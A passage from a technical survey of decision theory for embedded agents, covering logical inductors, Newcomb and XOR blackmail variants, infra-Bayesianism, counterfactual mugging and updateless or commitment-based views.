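If the agent sometimes took the $10 anyway, the rich trader would lose its bets. Garrabrant therefore considers an agent that explores, taking each act with a small probability ε regardless of the payoff it expects. Instead of a source of randomness, the agent can use a sentence *S* that is true exactly when the price of *S* is below ε, and explore on the days when *S* is true. The price of *S* converges to ε, and no efficient trader can predict when the agent will explore much better than by assigning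 probability ε every day. In the example with the two bills, the agent learns what the $10 bill is worth and takes it on all but a small proportion of days.

Exploration can lead the agent to take disastrous acts. It also changes what the agent learns about predictors. An exploring agent can take an act either because it looks best or because the exploration rule selects it, and a predictor may foresee the act only in the first case.

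Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. At first the agent cooperates on 95% of days, and the opponent, which cannot foresee when the agent will explore, cooperates with probability 0.95. With the payoffs used earlier, the agent gets an average of 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 from cooperating and 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 1 = 4.8 from an unforeseen defection, so it learns to defect. The opponent comes to expect this and also defects, leaving both with about 1. The agent never sees a connection between its move and the opponent's, because on any given day the opponent's move is the same whether or not the agent explores.

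### Newcomb's problem with an equal predictor

Abram Demski examined two decision rules that use a logical inductor with exploration. The evidential rule picks the act with the highest expected utility conditional on taking that act. The causal rule conditions instead on taking the act as an exploration. This uses exploration as a randomised experiment, which should remove any correlation between the act and its causes.

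In his version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor uses the agent's own logical inductor, which assigns probability *p* to the agent one-boxing. The agent's utility is 10*p*, minus 1 if it one-boxes.

The inductor predicts its own prices with increasing accuracy, so it can also predict *p*. Its estimate of utility is 10*p* − 1 conditional on one-boxing and 10*p* conditional on two-boxing, with the same *p* in both cases. The evidential agent therefore two-boxes except when it explores. If it one-boxes on 1% of days, its average utility is about 0.1, whereas an agent that always one-boxed would get 9.

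This is surprising because one-boxing in Newcomb's problem usually distinguishes EDT from CDT. Demski attributes the result to the evidential agent knowing its own policy. Once the agent knows how likely it is to one-box, the act gives it no further evidence about the prediction. The agent thus satisfies a version of Jeffrey's ratifiability condition.

The result depends on how much the predictor knows. If the predictor knows exactly what the agent will do, including when it explores, one-boxing is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and two-boxing is worth 0. Both agents then one-box. The causal agent does so because it learns from its experiments that the money depends on its action.

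### XOR blackmail

The causal rule has its own failure. In XOR blackmail, a researcher can predict both the agent and a rare disaster. The researcher sends the agent a letter asking for money if exactly one of these is true:

- The disaster has happened.
- The agent will pay on receiving the letter.

(In logic, "XOR" means "one or the other but not both".) The agent knows this rule. In Demski's version, the disaster has a 1% probability and costs 2, and the researcher asks for 1.

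An agent that has received the letter can infer that if it pays, there has been no disaster, and if it refuses, there has been one. EDT therefore seems to recommend paying, which costs 1 instead of 2. CDT recommends refusing, since paying doesn't prevent the disaster. Refusing is also the better policy. An agent that pays gets the letter in the 99% of cases without a disaster, so it loses 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01 on average. An agent that refuses loses 0.01 × 2 = 0.02.

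Demski shows that the causal agent learns to pay. It judges each act by what happened when it explored after getting a letter. Because the researcher predicted the explorations too, there had been a disaster whenever the agent refused and none when it paid. Exploration was supposed to separate the act from everything the agent does not affect, but it cannot do this for something that already takes the exploration into account.

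The two rules differ less than you would expect from their names. According to Demski, both rules one-box and pay the blackmailer when the predictor is perfect, and neither does either when it is fallible, though he did not prove all of this. An agent that learns in this way treats anything that carries more information about its act than the agent has as depending on that act. A defender of logical dependence would welcome this for a Newcomb predictor, but it is wrong for the disaster, because the act affects whether the letter arrives and not whether the disaster happens.

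Demski later noticed that an agent can also refuse the blackmailer for a bad reason. Suppose the agent explores by avoiding any act it is too sure of taking, and the disaster is much rarer than exploration. If the agent often paid, most letters would come when it was about to pay. It would then be nearly certain of paying whenever it received a letter, so the exploration rule would make it refuse. The agent therefore rarely pays, but only because its expectation of paying keeps triggering the exploration rule.

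The same rule harms the agent in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. If the agent often saw full boxes, it would become too sure of one-boxing, and the rule would make it take both. The predictor foresees this, and after a while the agent only finds an empty box.

### Agents that test promises

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid conditional expectations for options the agent does not choose. Their boundedly rational inductive agent faces a series of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each. The theory defines this reward only for the option the agent chooses.

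For each decision, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for it. A rational agent has to meet two conditions:

- No overestimation: in the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- Coverage: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it infinitely often by doing what it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the total of the rewards on those tests minus the rewards it promised. On the occasions when the agent rejects the hypothesis, this record must fall without limit.

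An agent that always takes the $5 bill cannot meet both requirements. Its estimates may not average more than $5, so a hypothesis that recommends the $10 bill and promises $10 keeps outbidding it. The agent must therefore test the hypothesis. Each test yields the promised $10, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero and the agent may not keep rejecting it. Unlike a conditional bet, a promise about an untaken act is therefore never simply void.

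The conditions also give an answer in the case where one option pays 1/2 and the other pays 1 only if the agent's program takes the first. A hypothesis that recommends the first option and predicts a payoff of 1/2 is always right. The agent must therefore get at least 1/2 on average, so it must take the first option almost always. It doesn't have to believe that the second option would have paid more.

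Oesterheld and his co-authors construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account, which starts at zero and receives a small allowance in every round. A hypothesis bids what it promises, or everything in its account if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much soon runs out of money, but its allowances add up to infinity, so it can always be tested again. The total allowance per round shrinks to zero, which limits overestimation.

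This agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, but it cannot be one of them. If it were, another hypothesis could recommend a different action from the one the agent takes and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test that hypothesis.

The bids are essential because a simpler agent, which just follows whichever policy has brought the highest rewards so far, could come to prefer a bad policy. It might happen to test a good policy only when every option is poor and the bad one when the options are rich. The promise in a bid lets the agent judge a policy by what was available at the time.

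### What these agents learn about predictors

If an option always pays at least *L* when taken, and the agent can easily identify that option and compute *L*, then the agent earns at least *L* on average in the long run. This theorem covers Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where one-boxing always pays the million, so the agent learns to one-box. A similar theorem covers options whose rewards look random to the agent. For example, in a series of bets on distant binary digits of π, the agent learns to value each digit at about 1/2.

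The agent can also learn to ignore a correlation. Suppose the predictor tests for a gene, and the agent either has the gene in every round or never has it. Two-boxing then always pays $1,000 more than one-boxing, so the agent learns to two-box without needing a graph to distinguish the gene from a real prediction.

The theory does less well against a predictor that fills the box if the agent has one-boxed in most earlier rounds. Suppose the agent settled on one-boxing. Its estimates could average no more than about $1,000,000, so a hypothesis that recommended two-boxing and promised $1,000,500 would repeatedly outbid it. The box would still be full in every test, so two-boxing would pay $1,001,000 and the agent could not keep rejecting the hypothesis. The agent therefore cannot settle on one-boxing. The theory accounts only for the reward in the present round, but two-boxing here lowers the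 rewards in later rounds.

For games, Oesterheld and his co-authors prove what they call a folk theorem. Two such agents can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed act, including patterns in which their acts vary together. In the prisoner's dilemma that guaranteed amount is 1, so the agents can learn to cooperate and get 3 each. The usual folk theorems for repeated games assume that players care about future rounds, but these agents do not.

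In the proof, the agents cooperate in most rounds and reserve a few for testing hypotheses that promise more than their estimates. When one agent tests a hypothesis that recommends defecting, the other defects too, so the hypothesis gets a payoff of 1 and its record falls, which sustains the cooperation. The agents have to coordinate these tests in advance, which the criterion doesn't require. The theorem also allows two agents that defect in nearly every round and cooperate just often enough to average slightly more than 1.

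Oesterheld and his co-authors also explain why they do not require the agent to randomise. Much of the research on learning from rewards asks an agent to minimise regret, the gap between what it earned and what another option would have earned. With independent randomness, an agent can make its average regret vanish. But suppose a predictor knows the probability *p* with which the agent takes option 1. Option 1 pays 1/4 + *p*/2, and option 2 pays *p*/4 more than that. The agent's expected reward is

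1/4 + *p*/2 + (1 − *p*)*p*/4

which is highest at *p* = 1, where the agent gets 3/4. Its regret is *p*²/4, which is lowest at *p* = 0, where the agent gets only 1/4. Minimising regret would therefore make the agent choose the worst policy, because regret holds the prediction fixed when it compares the options.

The theory gives no guidance on a single decision that the agent will never face again, because its requirements all concern the long run. It also doesn't make the agent's estimates obey the laws of probability, and it leaves open whether the agents' play in a game converges to a Nash equilibrium or a correlated equilibrium.

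### Planning for the worst forecast

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, starts from a different problem. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of its environment, but the real environment may be too complicated for any description the agent can consider. This is unavoidable if the environment contains a predictor that simulates the agent. Kosoy gave both problems as reasons for the theory on the podcast AXRP (2021).

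An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. It can describe part of the world and leave the rest open, for example by constraining the even-numbered bits of a sequence but not the odd ones. The agent evaluates each policy by its expected utility under the least favourable distribution in the set, and picks the policy that scores highest. In AXRP's episode 14 (2022), Kosoy argues against averaging over the set instead, because any average turns the agent back into an ordinary Bayesian. An agent that averaged might pay 40 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the next odd bit is 1. The infra-Bayesian agent would pay nothing, since its hypothesis allows for the bit to be 0.

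In Newcomb's problem, the hypothesis contains one environment for each forecast the predictor might make. If the agent's act contradicts the forecast, the agent goes to an imaginary outcome called Nirvana, which is better than any real one, so the worst case is never one in which the forecast is wrong.

| | Forecast of one-boxing | Forecast of two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One-box** | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
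| **Two-box** | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent one-boxes. It compares whole policies and treats the forecast as an unknown, so it never has to work out what an actual one-boxer would get by two-boxing.

*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* presents a newer version that replaces the imaginary outcome with semi-environments, whose probabilities can add up to less than 1. The agent minimises its expected loss, and the missing probability adds nothing to that loss, so a wrong forecast again cannot be the worst case.

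The method also works for XOR blackmail. An agent that refuses to pay loses 0.02 whether the researcher forecasts refusal or payment. If the researcher forecasts payment, the letter comes when there is no disaster, and the agent contradicts the forecast by refusing, so its only loss comes from the 1% chance of a disaster. An agent that pays loses 1.01 if the researcher forecasts payment, so the agent refuses.

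Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is harder. Suppose the agent would one-box on seeing a full box, but the predictor forecasts that it would two-box. The predictor therefore leaves the box empty, and the agent takes the $1,000 without ever contradicting the forecast. In the worst case, then, a one-boxer gets $1,000, the same as a two-boxer, so the agent has no reason to prefer one-boxing. This difficulty disappears if the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake and the agent plays many rounds. A one-boxer will eventually see a full box and contradict the false forecast, which removes that forecast from the worst case. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* analyzes the opaque, transparent and noisy versions separately, for agents that face them repeatedly.

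The hypothesis determines which mismatches count as impossible. If the predictor tests for a gene, a carrier can two-box without contradicting the hypothesis. In the worst case, one box is then empty whatever the agent does, so the agent takes both. A hypothesis therefore plays the same role as the graph in FDT, but an agent can consider several hypotheses and learn which to rely on. The aim is to guarantee that if one of them is true, the agent will eventually do about as well as it would expect to under that hypothesis. No such guarantee is possible if a single mistake can do permanent harm.

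More technical work, including *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), studies how fast such agents can learn and how much computation they need. In one construction in *Regret Bounds*, a hypothesis about an act sets only a lower bound, *c*, on the expected value of some quantity and leaves everything else about the outcome open. Implementations are at an early stage. A proof of concept handles decisions with finitely many outcomes, in which nothing carries over from one round to the next.

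Demski is concerned that infra-Bayesian agents need not give probability 1 to what they can prove. They may cross the troll's bridge simply because they drop any hypothesis that performs badly there, which would not explain how an agent that does reason logically should think about crossing. Kosoy asked for a case where ignoring logic in this way would make an agent fail. Demski had none and did not claim that such an agent would be defective, but he thinks a capable agent will reason logically somewhere inside, and he wants a theory of how it should do so.

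## Dependence on computations the agent has already carried out

An agent's probabilities show no dependence between facts it already knows, so it can lose a useful dependence by thinking for longer, even if it makes no mistakes.

### Simulating the predictor

The problem known as "agent simulates predictor" is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor does not run the agent's program. It relies on a general understanding of how the agent reasons and how much it can compute. The agent can run the predictor from start to finish, with this result:

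1. The agent runs the predictor and learns whether the opaque box is full.
2. Whatever it learns stays certain when it supposes one-boxing and when it supposes two-boxing.
3. Two-boxing therefore pays $1,000 more, and the agent takes both boxes.
4. The predictor knows how the agent reasons, so it can foresee step 3 without running the agent. It leaves the box empty.

The agent gets $1,000. A slower agent that could not run the predictor might still have treated the forecast as dependent on its choice, taken only one box, and received $1 million.

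The example of the proof-searching agent that tries the highest payoff first shows that understanding the predictor well does not cause the loss. Suppose the predictor also searches for proofs, with one side using PA and the other using ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that PA's theorems are true.

If the agent runs a long proof search in PA and the predictor runs a short one in ZFC, the agent can trace the predictor's whole search and prove what the box contains. It then proves either that two-boxing pays $1,001,000 or that it pays $1,000, and takes both boxes in either case. ZFC has a short proof that the agent will do so, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

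If the two systems are swapped, the agent has ZFC and a short search, while the predictor has PA and a long one. The agent cannot trace the predictor's search, but it can quickly prove that the search will yield no falsehoods. It therefore knows that the forecast will match its act, without knowing what the forecast is, and that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. It finds no proof of anything better, so it one-boxes. The predictor can trace the agent's short search in PA, so it fills the box.

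The usual defence of two-boxing also applies to an agent that has already run its predictor, but anyone choosing which agent to build would build one that one-boxes.

The same disadvantage arises between players. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game in which the better predictor loses, and such games are easy to construct. Suppose two players each demand a whole number of dollars, and each gets its demand only if the total is at most $10. The first player always demands $9. If the second player foresees this, it can do no better than demand $1. If the second player were known to be bad at predicting, the first would have much less reason to expect to get $9.

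### A mugging that turns on a digit of π

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* starts with a reliable predictor tossing an ordinary coin. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The post then replaces the coin with the 10,000th digit of π, with even for tails and odd for heads.

An agent that has no idea of the digit's parity should value a policy of paying at

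1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950

Once the agent knows that the digit is even, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned some fact, so it pays in the coin case. The digit case is harder because the parity of a digit of π, unlike the result of a coin toss, could not have been different.

The predictor's task becomes harder too. If the digit is odd, the predictor has to work out what the agent would do if it were even. With the coin, it can run a copy of the agent and tell it that the coin landed tails, but a copy told that the digit is even can calculate the digit and find that the report is false. An agent could exploit this by paying only when its own calculation gives an odd digit. If the digit is even, the agent keeps its $100. If it is odd, the copy pays and the real agent gets $10,000. This policy is worth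 $5,000 beforehand, which is more than always paying.

To prevent this, the predictor would have to alter the copy's calculation so that the result was even. Martín Soto objects, in a 2023 draft quoted in the comments on *Stop Doing Decision Theory Without Metaphysics*, that nobody has a principled way to identify which part of an agent's computation calculates the parity.

Elias Schmied, who wrote the post, answered that some part of the computation obviously does. He suggested treating the digit like the coin, since learning a mathematical fact is also an experience and could mislead the agent. An agent that has calculated an even digit might be a version of itself that made an error, while the digit is really odd. If the probability of this is *p*, paying is worth $10,000*p* − $100(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above about 1%. A careful agent makes ordinary errors far less often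 than that. A predictor that could alter the calculation perfectly would raise *p* to 1/2, but this requires the operation that Soto says nobody can define.

*Should Logical Probabilities Be Updateless Too?* gives an argument for paying that does not rely on mistakes. An AI that cannot calculate the millionth digit of π writes a program, P, to face the mugging in its place. P will have as much computing power as it needs, and the AI gets the winnings. The AI only has to decide whether P should pay if asked, which is equivalent to deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI should take that bet, so P will pay even if the digit's parity is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. If the AI wants to act as it would have programmed P to act, it seems to need a fixed "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that it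 keeps using after learning which are true.

### Returning to an earlier state of ignorance

Garrabrant explains in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* why an agent built on a logical inductor has no such prior. In his example, the agent can again take $5 or $10. There is also a bit, *b*, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent knows *b*, but the predictor does not. If *b* is 1, the agent gets a large reward, say $100, provided the predictor forecasts that it would take the $5 if *b* were 0.

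The best policy is to take the $5 when *b* is 0 and the $10 when *b* is 1, for an average of ($5 + $110)/2 = $57.50. The agent instead learns to take the $10 every time and averages $10. When *b* is 0, the forecast earns it nothing, so the $10 looks better. When *b* is 1, the forecast matters, but it concerns what the agent would do if *b* were 0, which its current choice does not affect. Garrabrant's predictor can foresee even the agent's random exploration, so exploration does not cause this failure.

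He thinks the structure is common. A person with no secret may still do well to decline to answer certain questions, because otherwise their silence would give them away whenever they did have one. Poker players bet on bad hands for a similar reason.

Before it learns *b*, the agent would like to commit to taking the $5 if *b* is 0. Garrabrant counts this as a failure of reflective stability, because the agent would prefer to run on a different decision theory. A Bayesian agent could go back to its prior and choose a policy for both values of *b*. All its later beliefs come from conditioning that prior on what it observes, so the prior already covers what it would believe in either case. A logical inductor's later prices do not come from conditioning its earlier ones. Its early prices are crude and often inconsistent, and they improve as traders find the errors. An agent that went back to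 them would no longer know *b*, but it would also lose most of what else it knew about the problem.

*Notes on Logical Priors from the MIRI Workshop* describes attempts to define a logical prior directly. One of them gives every complete theory, consistent or not, a "quality" between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the theory satisfies a randomly drawn consistency constraint. A statement's quality is the highest quality of any complete theory containing it, so a false claim about a digit of π can have a quality only a little below 1. This approach has a problem when the predictor has to evaluate what the agent would do if the digit were different. A theory with the wrong digit must break some constraint, and it is not clear that a theory would score higher for breaking one unrelated to the agent.

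It is also unclear which of its past states of knowledge an agent should reason from. In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, two parties with different goals are about to build an AI together. They could fix the weight of each goal now, or let the AI set the weights later, when it knows more of the relevant mathematics. One party, which wants as many staples as possible, can argue that they should bargain as if both knew even less than they do. If an agent can base a choice on what it knew in the past, we need a reason for it to use what it knew this morning rather than what it knew last year, when it knew less.

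### Rewinding a logical inductor

An agent could choose a policy while it knows little and let that policy use what it learns later. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Abram Demski describes an agent that runs a logical inductor to an early stage, *f*(*n*), and uses its prices to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes the inductor's prices at a much later stage, *n*, and returns an act, so the agent can still use what it works out between the two stages.

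In the mugging, a policy of paying looks worth $4,950 as long as the digit is too hard to calculate by stage *f*(*n*). The method also handles the agent that simulates its predictor. The predictor cannot run the agent up to stage *n*, but if *f*(*n*) is small enough, it can run the part that chooses the policy. At stage *f*(*n*), the agent doesn't yet know the forecast and expects it to follow the policy, so it chooses to one-box whatever it later learns about the box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure of one-boxing, the agent can do slightly better by one-boxing just over 95% of the time, which earns it nearly $1,000,050 on average.

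Demski nevertheless calls the method a "dirty trick", mainly because it doesn't determine *f*. If *f* grows more slowly, the agent pays in muggings whose digits are easier to compute, but it chooses its policy with cruder beliefs and takes longer to reach sensible ones. To pay when the digit is very easy, it has to take seriously possibilities that a little more thought would have ruled out.

Sometimes no stage is early enough for the agent to choose its policy. Demski imagines an agent whose creator will run it only if it will predictably plant flowers. Planting is a nuisance, but the agent would rather plant flowers than never exist. It plants them if it chooses its policy before it knows whether it exists. But if the inductor starts out with axioms about the agent, or with the agent's sense data, it may know from the beginning that the agent exists.

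The agent also cannot revise its policy. A good policy might consider what other policies would do and imitate the better ones, but nothing guarantees that the early stage will choose such a policy. According to a proof that Demski sketched but had not checked in detail, Troll Bridge also remains unsolved, because the early stage eventually includes the argument that crossing is bad, however slowly *f* grows. One reader doubted the sketch.

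Another suggestion in the comments was to add more levels, so that a very early stage decides how to use a fairly early stage, which decides how to use the latest one. Soto replied that extra levels give more protection against learning too much too soon, but also leave more of the decision to the least informed stage. He thinks no general solution exists, because an agent would already need to know which information it wants in order to choose a stage that is neither chaotic from too little information nor compromised by too much. He would look for a choice of *f* that suits the actual world, or human intuitions about it.

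Demski concludes that there may be no single correct account of what would follow if an agent chose differently. An agent gets a different account at each level of processing power. Some come close to what people want from a counterfactual, but none stands out as the right one. Whether a forecast depends on a choice would then be relative to how far somebody has reasoned.

### Forgetting only what depends on the choice

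*Operationalizing FDT* proposes a more selective kind of forgetting. Vivek Hebbar introduces it with the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem. An agent is stranded in the desert, and a driver who can predict the agent's behavior will take it to town only if it will pay on arrival. In Hebbar's version, the rescue is worth 1,000 and the payment costs 1. The agent is now in town and has to decide whether to pay.

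An FDT agent sets the value of "my algorithm pays" in a graph of logical facts. If it sets the value to "yes", the driver rescues the agent, which gets 999. If "no", the agent stays in the desert and gets 0. But the agent can see that it is in town. If it holds that observation fixed, it is in town whichever value it sets, and it saves 1 by not paying.

In a logical graph, the agent can observe facts downstream of its own choice, so the definition of the "do" operator has to specify what happens to those observations. CDT does not have this problem, because everything downstream of a physical act lies in the future and the agent has not observed it. The definition must also specify whether to cut the links into the choice from upstream, as the causal operator does. With two options for each, there are four possible operators.

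A second case, logical XOR blackmail, tests the upstream links. Early in life, an agent finds a proof that exactly one of two things will happen: it will die soon, or it will set fire to $10. Burning the money is not upstream of dying. Suppose instead that some logical fact upstream of both produces the connection. The operators then give these results:

| | Pays the driver | Burns the $10 |
|---|---|---|
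| **Cut upstream links, keep observations** | No | No |
| **Cut upstream links, forget downstream facts** | Yes | No |
| **Keep upstream links and observations (EDT)** | No | Yes |
| **Keep upstream links, forget downstream facts** | Yes | Yes |

Hebbar wants an agent that pays the driver without having committed beforehand, which requires forgetting. He is undecided about cutting the links, because an agent that burns the money may be treating mere evidence as a reason, but keeping the links seems more likely to let it cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does. He also suspects that the blackmail could never arise. An agent that refused to update on observations would have trouble proving such a statement unless burning the money really was upstream of dying.

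Selective forgetting does not make the agent pay in the mugging. The digit of π does not depend on the agent's choice, so when the agent compares paying with refusing, it still knows that the digit is even. Hebbar accepts that, to recommend paying, his theory would need a separate rule about earlier commitments.

His agent also never updates on its observations, because one choice can settle what several copies do. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a fair coin decides whether a woman wakes once (heads) or twice (tails), with no memory of any earlier waking. On one view, she should think tails twice as likely as heads when she wakes, because tails leads to twice as many wakings. If she also counts a bet on tails twice because she will make it at both wakings, she accepts odds of 4 to 1 where 2 to 1 would be right. If she doesn't update, she still treats heads and tails as equally likely, so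 she doubles only the bet and accepts 2 to 1.

The agent still has to update on logical arguments to some extent, or it could not reason at all. It may therefore update on the result of a sum it does in its head, but not on one it reads from a calculator. Hebbar calls this boundary arbitrary and ugly, but knows of no better one.

### Rational choice or prior commitment

An agent that could bind itself before going into the desert would bind itself to pay the driver. In *Reframing LessWrong-Style Decision Theory as Commitment* (2026), Schmied suggests that FDT and its relatives are really about such commitments. (LessWrong is the web forum where much of this work first appeared.) On this view, people should commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who does this acts as FDT recommends, without having to believe that a choice can affect the past or that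 every resulting act is rational.

Schmied applies this to a case adapted from MacAskill. The last person in the universe must take one of two boxes. The left box contains a bomb, in plain view, that will burn them to death. The right box will cover the room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. A predictor, now dead, put the bomb in the left box only if it predicted that the person, on seeing it, would take the right box. The predictor was wrong only once in a trillion trillion times.

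FDT recommends the left box. Judged in advance, committing to the left box carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning to death, while committing to the right box almost certainly means hours of cleaning. The left box is the better commitment unless death by fire is about 10²⁴ times as bad as the cleaning. MacAskill and Bentham's Bulldog consider this case decisive against FDT because the person can see the bomb. On Schmied's reading, the person made a sensible commitment and was extraordinarily unlucky. This reading doesn't require calling it rational to take the bomb, although the person still takes it.

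Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, objected in the comments that this gives up the word "rational" too easily. He did not want to accept that people should force their future selves to be irrational until someone had ruled out a more elegant theory, on which an agent does the rational thing at all times. Schmied answered that rationality could have two sides, one about what depends on a choice and the other about keeping faith with one's past self. He offered the proposal mainly to start conversations with sceptics, and thinks FDT's defenders are closer to the truth. Dai doubted that winning people over this way would be worth the confusion it might cause later.

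A reader of Schmied's blog took the opposite view from Dai's, arguing that Newcomb problems just show that the rational algorithm to adopt need not output the rational act, much as the best moral rule can require an act that is not the best one available. Schmied replied that FDT's supporters make the stranger claim that the act itself is correct. He agrees with them, but thinks they have not explained why, and that to do so they would have to say which of the situations an agent considers are real.

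Another commenter on the commitment proposal gave part of such an explanation. On this account, the decision of the person facing the bomb determines how much weight a world with that bomb ever had, compared with the other relevant possibilities, but does not change anything that has happened. Schmied thought this was still a metaphysical claim, since it treats what the person sees as almost certainly not real.

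It may not matter who is right in the hitchhiker's case. One participant in the discussion noted that an agent only has to imagine a commitment made before it learned it would face the problem. That doesn't work for the digit of π, because the agent may have calculated the digit years before it heard of any mugging. Since then, a commitment to pay has always looked like a certain loss of $100. The imagined commitment has to predate the calculation, and the agent needs some other reason to let that earlier self decide.
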